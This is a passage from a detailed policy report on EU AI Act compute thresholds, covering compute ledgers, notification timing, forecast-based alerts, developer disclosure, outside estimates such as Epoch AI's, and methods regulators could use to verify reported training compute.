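The guidelines also use a looser test than the Act. A developer may have to notify during training if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. A developer that puts the chance at 70 per cent doesn't know that the model will meet the threshold, but would probably call it reasonably likely. Since the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, planning around the looser test is safer. The Commission goes further on its page about the guidelines, where it tells developers to notify it when "developing"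 a model with systemic risk.

A plan to train such a model can be enough to require notification. When the rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notifications within two weeks even from companies that were only planning to train one.

The notification gives the estimate to only two significant figures, which can hide whether a model is over the threshold. Totals of 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP both round to 1.0 × 10^25, but only the second is over the threshold. The ledger should therefore keep the unrounded number.

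A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk. Before training, it has to rely on forecasts, such as test scores predicted from smaller models. Erben and colleagues expect this to be difficult and suggest comparisons with existing models of similar design. The European Commission may consider evidence that arrives after the notification, which removes one reason to delay notifying. But the extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, even if the developer is contesting the classification.

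If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer still has to notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A large new round of training could be such a change, so the alert for that model should stay on.

The Commission also expects providers to estimate, before a large run, whether the model will pass 10^23 FLOP, its indicator for general-purpose models. Its FAQ refers to cumulative compute for this estimate, unlike the guidelines, which are more detailed and probably the better source to follow. But an alert takes little effort, so it can use the higher cumulative figure.

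### Why a running total warns too late

The simplest alert would watch the ledger and send a message when the total came close to the threshold. The time left at that point is:

t = (T − S) ÷ (N × H × U)

T is the threshold, S is the compute used so far, and N × H × U is the run's speed, as in the hardware-based formula. For 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the speed is about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes take to reach the threshold, starting from zero compute.

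| H100 chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time from 80% of 10^25 to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 146 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 6 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 14 hours | 29 days |

An alert at 80 per cent of the threshold gives the developer a month to react on the smallest cluster, but on the largest the run might cross the threshold overnight. If the developer using the largest cluster noticed only when the model crossed the threshold, and then took the full two weeks to notify, the run would have reached 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the deadline.

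No alert percentage fixes this, because even an alert at the first operation would give less than two weeks' warning if a new model were trained on more than about 21,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

An update can reach the threshold even faster than a new run, because it adds to an existing total. Larch-1, the hypothetical model that an update pushes past the threshold, had 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP of headroom. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use that up in less than six hours.

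A running total is still useful for checking the forecast. It can also act as a backstop if the job scheduler pauses a run when the total reaches a set figure, until someone approves more compute.

### When developers know

Few companies describe how they plan their training runs. Erben and colleagues pieced together a typical timeline from limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

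| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model design and amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Training settings and a tested design |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
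| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute |

Scaling experiments are small training runs that help a developer predict how a large one will behave. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at the next stage, resource commitment, when the developer has a confident estimate but hasn't yet spent most of the compute.

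Their executive summary gives two other timings. According to one passage, developers typically become certain enough roughly one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. According to another, a first notification should follow the final decision on compute allocation, typically three to four weeks before training.

These two figures can both be right if companies allocate chips before they know how much compute a run will use. A company might assign chips to a project a month ahead, then settle the model's size and the length of the run a week or two later, once it has the results of the last experiments. The allocation caps the run's compute, but the actual amount depends on the final configuration.

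The table's "days to 2 weeks" is harder to reconcile with "3–4 weeks", because finalising an allocation and committing resources sound like the same step. Erben and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they warn that timelines vary considerably between organisations. None of these figures is precise enough to serve as a deadline.

The choice affects when the Commission learns of a run. A developer that knows four weeks before launch that a run will cross the threshold must notify the Commission at least two weeks before launch. One that knows only a week before launch may notify it as late as a week into training. By then, a run on 100,000 H100s could already have used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so even an on-time notification can reach the Commission after the model has crossed the threshold.

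For the largest models, though, the exact week hardly matters. If a company reserves 100,000 H100s for 60 days of pre-training, the run would use about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP even at 20 per cent utilisation. Halving both the number of chips and the length of the run would still leave a total of 2.6 × 10^25. As soon as the plan is firm, perhaps months ahead, the company knows without any scaling experiments that the model will cross the EU threshold. The estimate of one to three weeks is more useful for models near the threshold, where a modest change in utilisation or data determines whether they cross it.

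Erben and colleagues propose following the first notification with a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. The argument for three stages is that an early notice helps a regulator prepare, for example by assigning experts, but contains little information about the risks of a model that does not exist yet. The guidelines do not adopt these stages.

The timeline may also shorten or disappear. A developer that gives an existing model a large amount of extra reinforcement learning has no new architecture to design and may need fewer experiments, so it can go from idea to training much faster. Some developers may move to continuous training, with no separate runs. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit to a training programme they expect to cross the threshold within a defined period. An alert could apply the same test to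 a rolling forecast, for example of the next six months.

### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below is one way to organise the alerts, and no law prescribes it. It uses a forecast, which is the compute already recorded plus all the compute still planned, including compute for post-training and for generating private synthetic data.

| Level | Forecast (FLOP) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 7.7 × 10^24 | Save the forecast |
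| Warning | From 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 | Re-estimate, draft a notification, and decide whether to shrink the plan |
| Notify | Above 10^25 | Record the date and notify the Commission within two weeks |

The developer calculates the forecast at four points:

1. **At budget approval.** Whoever requests the chips enters their type and number, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest likely duration. The alert uses the longest. Erben and colleagues recommend including the same details in a notification, so the form also serves as a first draft.
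2. **At launch.** Engineers replace the assumed utilisation with the results of scaling experiments. They also calculate the forecast from model size and planned tokens, and look into any large gap between the two figures.
3. **During the run.** Software adds the compute used so far to the compute remaining, at least once a day on a large cluster. It repeats the calculation whenever someone changes the number of chips, the amount of data or the end date.
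4. **Before any update or derived model.** The forecast includes all the compute that the new version inherits. If the original model belongs to another company, the developer also compares its own planned compute with a third of the original's.

At the fourth point, forecasting compute for the whole model family as well as for each version is sensible, because the wording of the European Commission's FAQ suggests that the compute of specialised branches should be added together.

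In a hypothetical example of the checks, a developer reserves 10,000 H100s for 21 days and assumes 35 per cent utilisation. It also plans 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP of synthetic data generation, which it finishes before launch, and 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training.

| Check | New information | Compute recorded (FLOP) | Forecast (FLOP) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | 21 days at 35% utilisation | 0 | 7.3 × 10^24 | Normal |
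| Launch | Experiments show 40% utilisation | 0.4 × 10^24 | 8.2 × 10^24 | Warning |
| Day 14 | Team extends the run to 27 days | 5.2 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | Notify |

On day 14 the recorded total is about half the threshold. It would still be below the threshold when pre-training ended on day 27, at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and would cross it during post-training. The forecast shows this crossing on the day the team extends the run, and the notification is due by day 28.

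The team could also cancel the extension, which would leave the finished model at 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A later update on the same cluster would reach the threshold after a little over five days of training. Article 52 doesn't address a developer that drops its plan within the two weeks, but a dated record of the change would explain why no notification followed.

The rise at launch happened because the developer had fixed the length of the run, so higher utilisation meant more training. If it had fixed the number of tokens instead, the run would have ended early with the same compute. The budget form should record whether the run length or the token count is fixed. It should also cover chip time left over when a run ends early, since researchers will probably use three free days on a large cluster for more training.

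### Where to set the warning level

The warning level of 7.7 × 10^24 is the 10^25 threshold divided by 1.3 to allow for a 30 per cent error, and is not itself set by law. A developer whose records are accurate to 10 per cent could use 9.1 × 10^24. For the American threshold of 10^26 operations, the same 30 per cent allowance gives 7.7 × 10^25.

Planned compute is usually less certain than recorded compute, so it helps to estimate the error in each separately. Suppose a model has used 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 10 per cent, and will use another 2.5 × 10^24, give or take 40 per cent. The forecast is 8.5 × 10^24. If both figures could be too low at once, perhaps because they rest on the same utilisation estimate, the errors add and the high estimate is 1.01 × 10^25. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the high estimate is 9.7 ×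 10^24. A developer should compare the high estimate with the 10^25 threshold, not with the warning level of 7.7 × 10^24, which already allows for error.

A low warning level produces many false alarms. A rough calculation can assume that errors follow a bell curve and that 95 per cent of them fall within the 30 per cent margin. For an estimate of 8 × 10^24, at the bottom of the warning band, there is then about a 5 per cent chance that the true total exceeds the threshold, so around nineteen in twenty warnings at that level would be false. The chance of exceeding the threshold rises to about 23 per cent at 9 × 10^24 and over a third at 9.5 × 10^24.

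That is acceptable for an internal check, which takes some engineering and legal time. Missing a crossing can have far worse consequences. The extra duties apply from the moment of crossing, and the Commission can designate a model whose developer failed to notify it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold does not necessarily mean a developer should notify the Commission, because few people would call that "reasonably likely". The guidelines do not attach a percentage to the phrase. If a developer forecasts compute above the threshold, not notifying is hard to justify, but whether to notify at a forecast of 9.5 × 10^24 is a matter of judgement. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, encourages informal contact during training, so a company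 in the upper part of the band can ask whether it should notify.

Notifying the Commission of a run that later falls short of the threshold seems to carry little legal risk. Article 52 sets no penalty for this, though it also has no procedure for withdrawing a notification. A developer may worry more about revealing its plans, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, although it must protect confidential business information when it does.

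The larger problem with false alarms is that people stop reading them, as they will if a system repeats the same warning every day of a three-month run. It is better to send a message only when the forecast moves to a new warning level or someone changes the plan. If a model still sits in the warning band for months, it is better to measure its utilisation more accurately than to raise the level that triggers the warning until the messages stop.

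### Forecasts in American rules

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report quarterly if they were carrying out training runs above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The proposal was meant to implement President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal is a useful contrast with the EU's approach, but an alert system does not need to include this threshold.

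The six-month window would have included part of the infrastructure planning stage, when Erben and colleagues consider estimates very uncertain. The government would have heard about runs earlier than the Commission does, including some that never took place. With quarterly reporting, a company could also have decided on a run just after filing one report and finished it before the next, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10^26 in 29 days. This would be rare for new models if planning takes as long as Erben and colleagues think, but it is more plausible for updates.

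The executive order also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, according to Erben and colleagues. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would not have needed reporting, since its combined peak is 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has started training a model and has used, or "intends to use", more than 10^26 operations. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a run, when it has recorded almost no compute in its ledger. The forecast from the launch check is the natural evidence of its intent. If it planned to use 9 × 10^25 operations and decided halfway through to use 1.1 × 10^26, the date of that decision matters because that is when it first intended to pass the threshold. SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's two-week notice of a planned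 run.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argues that companies should share more information before large runs, including the expected FLOP and start and end dates. Government evaluators could then keep staff free for when training ends. They could also check whether the planned duration, compute, amount of data and predicted capabilities are consistent with each other. Belfield accepts that dates and compute can reveal costs and release plans to competitors, and would let companies share sensitive details only with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

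He expects the burden to be small because companies already hold this information. That is plausible for a developer with a working alert system, which has to collect most of it anyway. But his paper is a short argument and does not measure the burden.

### Compute triggers for safety tests

Some developers have also used compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Early versions of their safety policies called for new tests whenever "effective compute" grew by a set factor: twofold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic in 2023, and sixfold at Google DeepMind in 2024. All three companies have since revised their policies, and it is unconfirmed whether the current versions keep these factors.

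The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, voluntary commitments that developers can use to show compliance, is more flexible. Its 2025 safety chapter lists training compute as one possible trigger for lighter evaluations between full ones, and lets developers choose the trigger values.

Developers can also use the forecast behind a legal alert to schedule these tests. If a test is due each time compute grows fourfold, and the last was at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the next is due at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation does the additional computation in a week, so evaluators who need more than a week to prepare must know the test date before the run starts.

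Effective compute includes gains from better algorithms as well as the raw FLOP in the ledger. If a new training method gets twice as much out of each operation, effective compute quadruples when the FLOP only doubles, so the test in this example is due at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that uses such a trigger needs to record its estimate of the algorithmic gain next to the raw count, but in a separate column, because the legal thresholds don't include that gain.

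## What developers disclose and what outsiders estimate

Developers publish little of what they record in their compute ledgers. Most of the largest publish no training-compute figure, so outsiders rely on estimates that can be wrong by a factor of three or more. EU authorities can obtain much better figures but must keep them confidential.

### Published figures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent survey, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness about their leading models. Nine of these concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including research, the length of the run, the hardware, who provided it, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

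| Company and model | Compute indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 4 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0 |

The average score is 26 per cent. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used. Nine companies named their compute provider. Only nine scored above zero, so the provider's name must be all that Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI disclosed about compute.

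Most companies that disclose their training compute are not near a threshold. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute also reveal the least. Writer put its compute costs at about $6 million, close to what DeepSeek reported for V3, which took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute prices vary, but Writer's model is probably also below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

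Outsiders can sometimes calculate a compute figure even when a company's score is low. DeepSeek got no credit for disclosing its final-run compute, but its technical report on V3, the model that R1 builds on, gives enough detail to calculate V3's compute in two ways. A perfect score is little evidence of a figure's quality, because the index gives credit for disclosing an amount whether or not the company includes a margin of error.

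Information on post-training is even rarer. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trial runs to choose training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Post-training therefore cost as much as the final pre-training run, which suggests that the old figure of 1 per cent is a poor default, even for a small model. It may not be half of the counted compute, however, because the Commission's guidelines exclude some experiments and dollars do not convert neatly into FLOP.

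Ten of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted for the index, including Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part and received no score. Another six submitted no report, so the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent and may have missed relevant information. The scores cover models chosen in May 2025. No later edition has been confirmed, nor has the publication of any compute figure under California's SB 53 or in a 2026 model card.

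Some documents that might contain such figures appear late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its model card and report for Gemini 2.5 after significant delays.

Companies that disclose no compute figures may still keep records. AI21 Labs disclosed 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Commercial sensitivity, which Belfield accepts as a concern, is a more likely explanation than an inability to calculate the figure. A published figure does not prove that a company keeps a ledger either, because anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can calculate a single total afterwards, without any record of synthetic data, fine-tuning or inherited weights.

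### What the EU authorities can see

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to document each general-purpose model. The *Model Documentation Form* lists what to record and who may see each item. The table covers the items most relevant to compute.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not shared |
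| How the developer measured it | Description | Description | Not shared |
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not shared |
| Training time | Days, and days of use for each type of chip | Range | Not shared |
| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Not shared |
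| Earlier models that this one modifies | Names and versions | Names and versions | Names and versions |

Developers give their business customers the information in the last column without being asked. The authorities see the information in their columns only if the AI Office requests it, for itself or for a national authority. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, according to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), an Italian-hosted copy of the Code's transparency chapter. Recipients must keep the information confidential. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the developer must supply the most up-to-date version by the deadline in the request. A company that reconstructs its compute figures only when asked may struggle to meet that deadline.

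The compute value for the AI Office has two significant figures, the same precision as in the notification for a model with systemic risk. The value for national authorities is only an order of magnitude, which is much less informative near a threshold. The form gives "10^24" as an example but does not specify how to round. For a model at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer might write 10^24, because the figure has not reached 10^25, or 10^25, because that is the nearest power of ten.

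It also has no field for the margin of error or the share of compute used for post-training. Both fit naturally in the description of the measurement method, where a developer should also state whether the figure covers only parameter updates or the full cumulative amount, since the guidelines use both totals.

The form records only part of a model's lineage. The entry for earlier models covers general-purpose models already on the market that the developer modified or fine-tuned. It would not show a distillation teacher or an unreleased model whose weights the developer reused. Developers do describe the models that generated their synthetic data, but in another field that goes to the AI Office and national authorities.

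The form doesn't give a company enough information to apply the one-third rule when it wants to modify someone else's model. Suppose the form gives the original model's size only as a range, 100 to 500 billion parameters, and the company has found elsewhere that the model trained on 12 trillion tokens. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, 6PD puts its training compute between 7.2 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold for becoming a provider could therefore be anywhere from 2.4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company can ask the original developer for the compute figure or plan around the lower threshold.

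Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It is unconfirmed whether a first version has appeared. Even a complete list would not show how much compute each model used, and it could include models below the compute threshold that the Commission had designated.

### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI maintains the main public source of training-compute estimates. Its database covers more than 3,700 models and was last updated on 24 November 2026, according to *AI scaling*. Its *Estimation* says that staff enter the developer's own compute figure if one is reported. Otherwise they prefer to count operations from the model's design and data, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess at utilisation.

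ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, shows how much guessing a hardware estimate can involve. OpenAI said that the largest version took roughly 2,500 days of computing on Nvidia V100 chips. It did not state the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit, at which a V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. It also assumed 30 per cent utilisation:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

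At 50 per cent utilisation, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, the result would be 1.35 × 10^22. A wrong guess about the number format can change the estimate more. Epoch AI says the estimate for another model, MedBERT, could be off by a factor of four because the number format is unknown, as is whether the developers used the chip's specialised circuits.

When a company discloses neither a model's design nor its training hardware, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. It checks the result by repeating the calculation with some tests left out and by considering what chips the developer had available.

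This method works only if the new model turns compute into capability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore restricted the comparison to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Even then, the curve could overestimate the training compute of a distilled model, because a small model trained on a strong teacher's outputs may get high scores with little compute of its own.

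A model with a higher version number or better performance did not necessarily take more compute to train. Epoch AI has estimated, for example, that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

Epoch AI grades each entry by how far off its estimate could be. Each grade states a factor, and the true value should fall within that factor of the estimate 90 per cent of the time. The last two columns below apply these factors to the EU threshold.

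| Grade | Possible error | Whole interval is above 10^25 if the estimate exceeds | Whole interval is below 10^25 if the estimate is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

Epoch AI grades GPT-4 "Speculative" because it had to infer the model's hardware and training time from second-hand reports. A model with that grade and an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anything from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, a range too wide to show whether it needs a notification. The compute figure may be more reliable than its grade, because the grade reflects whichever of compute, parameters and amount of data is least certain. Epoch AI's figures for the closed flagship models of 2026 are unconfirmed, and any that exist should be read with their grades.

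Even a perfect estimate might not match the legal total. Epoch AI includes the compute of any pre-trained model that a developer builds on, but it records fine-tuning in a separate column. For Larch-1.1, in the invented Larch family, it would probably list 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training in the main column and the later training in the fine-tuning column. Outsiders might never learn about the 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP used for private synthetic data. The cumulative total under the Commission's guidelines is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, but someone who looked only at the main column would place the model well below the threshold.

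These estimates are good enough for studying trends, where tenfold or hundredfold differences matter most, but they are a poor substitute for a developer's own records in determining whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. If a public estimate puts a model above a threshold and the developer's ledger does not, the developer would be wise to find out why before a regulator asks.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

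The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as training runs get larger. Outside estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The paper forecasts these counts to the end of 2028, and the table gives its median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
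|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast starts from the world's total computing for AI and divides it up:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and the historical growth in training compute of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
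2. Training released models takes 40 per cent of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the next two years. The rest goes to research and to running models.
3. The largest model of each year takes between 5 and 50 per cent of the training compute.
4. The remaining models follow the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when those within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90 per cent of training compute.
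5. A computer program draws models at random from each size band until it has used up the band's compute. It repeats the whole process 1,000 times.

In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models trained with between about 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP used 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If a typical model in that range took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that total would be enough for about six models.

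Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90 per cent interval. This is weaker evidence that the forecast will hold than they suggest when they call it considerable, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. The result for 2024 is more encouraging, with a median estimate of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP against 24 in the database, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

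Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's medians of 7 and 24. For 2027, its less aggressive scenario gave about 10 models and its more aggressive one about 80. The agreement between the two forecasts is only mildly reassuring, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. There is no confirmed count for late 2026. MLex reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median for that threshold rising by 32 during 2026.

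The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, when the rate would be almost one a week. The AI Office could have fewer to examine, because some of the models will never be sold in the EU and some image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. It could also have more, because the database leaves out less prominent models and the forecast ignores companies that modify other developers' models.

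Ledger entries will far outnumber models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 builds on V3's pre-training, and it does not count other post-trained versions separately either. If each of the 165 models in the 2028 median had five recorded versions, an authority checking every total would have 825 to check, plus the data-generation jobs behind them. It would also need to look at some models just below the threshold, which neither forecast covers and where a missing entry is most likely to change the result.

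Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the number of models it covers in 2028, from 165 to 81. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is still far fewer than 81. A threshold set relative to the training compute of the largest model so far would come closer. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of that compute, and that this number will stay fairly stable through 2028.

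But a relative threshold would be harder for developers to plan around. Today a developer can compare its forecast with a number in the law. Under a relative rule, it would need to know how much compute the largest existing model had used, which that model's developer may not have published. If the best outside estimate were rated "Speculative", the threshold would be uncertain by a factor of 31 in either direction. A regulator that adopted such a rule would have to collect the figures itself and announce the threshold in FLOP early enough for companies to use it in their alerts.

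## Methods for checking a reported compute figure

An authority that receives a compute figure has to confirm that the developer used the amount it declared, and also find training runs that nobody declared. Erben and colleagues survey methods for both tasks, and researchers have since tested a few in the laboratory. Most of the evidence still consists of proposals and prototypes.

Two hypothetical omissions help compare the methods. In the first, Model A's developer leaves out the January entry for generating synthetic data, so the planned February run appears to end just below the EU threshold instead of just above it. In the second, a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reports nothing.

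### Documents and cross-checks

The AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from developers. An annex to the study by Erben and colleagues recommends that developers keep five records for such requests.

| Record | What an authority can do with it |
|---|---|
| Chips and clusters allocated to each phase of training | Calculate the peak speed available |
| Utilisation, both measured and predicted from scaling experiments | Convert peak speed to actual speed |
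| Estimation method and its assumptions | Repeat the developer's calculation |
| Length of training | Complete the hardware-based estimate |
| Model design, including total and active parameters | Make an architecture-based estimate |

The list omits the amount of training data, but the architecture-based formula needs that figure, so it belongs with the estimation method. Erben and colleagues cite two sections of Meta's technical report on Llama 3 as an example of similar documentation, but the report lacks complete information on the dataset and a training timeline.

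The list follows the experts' counting rule, which excludes reusable synthetic data, so all five of Model A's records could be accurate while the January entry was missing. A developer that follows the Commission's rule should also keep logs of its data-generation jobs and a record of where each model's starting weights came from.

The easiest check is to compare the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates already differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. The comparison is better at exposing a wrong peak speed or parameter count than a missing job. The January job, for example, is only 8.5 per cent of Model A's total, and a developer that forgot it would probably leave it out of both estimates, so the two would still agree. The developer also supplies the figures for both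 estimates and could falsify them.

An authority can make a third estimate from electricity use, by working out how many chip-hours the energy would have supported. The January job could stand out more in this estimate than in the FLOP total, because chips run well below their peak speed when they generate text. At 10 per cent utilisation, the job would take about 2.2 million H100 hours. Pre-training, with almost ten times as many operations, would take 5.5 million at 40 per cent. The energy figure has to come from a meter or a bill that covers the whole site. If the developer calculates it from the jobs in its ledger, a job left out of the ledger will be missing from the energy figure too.

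### Chip logs and invoices

Job logs and invoices give an auditor a total to compare with the ledger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a strict version of this check, called compute accounting. A data centre registers how its chips have been used, a verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

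The difficulty grows with the size of the cluster. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours at 40 per cent utilisation, which is 8 per cent of a year's capacity on 10,000 chips. To rule out such a run, the data centre would have to account for more than 92 per cent of that capacity. With 100,000 chips, it would have to account for more than 99.2 per cent. Ruling out another job like Model A's in January would require 97.4 per cent on the smaller cluster and over 99.7 per cent on the larger one.

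A register can also list every job but mislabel some of them. The January job might appear as "customer traffic" or "exploratory research", neither of which counts towards Model A's total. The chip-hours would still add up, so the auditor would have to check what happened to the job's output.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps, devices that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI servers. A verifier could re-run part of a declared job and check that the results match the samples. The verifier could also have the operator fill most of the cluster's memory with specified data, leaving little room for a second job. Tapping the connections between individual chips would be very difficult, so the proposal mainly covers traffic between servers. The verifier would also need a computer that both sides trust with the developer's code and data,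 which the earlier paper on compute accounting calls "a tall order".

### Data from cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and a developer would find it harder to falsify the cloud company's records than its own. Erben and colleagues suggest that authorities ask cloud companies about the type and size of a customer's work. Tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network for several weeks would suggest a large training run. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation gives an estimate of the compute available to the customer.

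This estimate is a rough upper limit. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days could have used about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, but might have spent half the time serving a finished model. The rental records alone would not contradict a declared figure of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. They would, however, make the unreported run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP much harder to hide, because the authority could ask why such a large customer had declared no model.

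The method works less well when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or are the same company. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need cooperation from other governments or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data as proof of compliance. A developer could request a monthly statement of chip-hours for each job and store it with the ledger. The statement could help the developer notice a missing entry before an authority did.

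Training spread over several sites is a smaller problem when one company owns them all. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that a single provider can combine its own records fairly easily, whereas separate providers do not pool theirs. The report likens splitting a run across providers to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. It argues that a well-chosen compute limit could force a developer to use more than ten providers to avoid reporting.

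For example, if each provider had to report customers that used more than 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need at least ten providers to hide a run of 10^25. Hiding an update is much easier. The training that took the hypothetical Larch-1 over the EU threshold used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer split it evenly between two providers, each would supply 0.6 × 10^24 and neither would have to report it. To catch such updates, an authority would need the providers' records for the whole model family, including jobs below the reporting limit.

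Compute bought through another company's model leaves even less evidence. Suppose Model A's developer had paid to use an outside model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 operations per parameter per token, 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP would correspond to 4 trillion tokens. None of this compute would be recorded in the developer's chip logs, cloud account or electricity bills, and the seller's chips would appear to be serving an ordinary customer.

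When a developer pays another company for synthetic data, the invoice is the best evidence of the compute used to generate it. If the seller charges by the token, the invoice includes samples that the developer later rejected, which the Commission also counts. An authority could ask the seller for the model's active parameter count and use it with the number of tokens to calculate the compute. It could also compare the ledger with the developer's documentation for the AI Office, which should describe the models that generated its synthetic data. If the documentation describes a model that has no matching ledger entry, the authority has good reason to ask for the invoices.

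### Telling training from other work

Rental records do not directly show whether a chip was training a model or running one. In several 2026 experiments, researchers tried to determine this from physical measurements, which an observer can take without access to a developer's data or weights.

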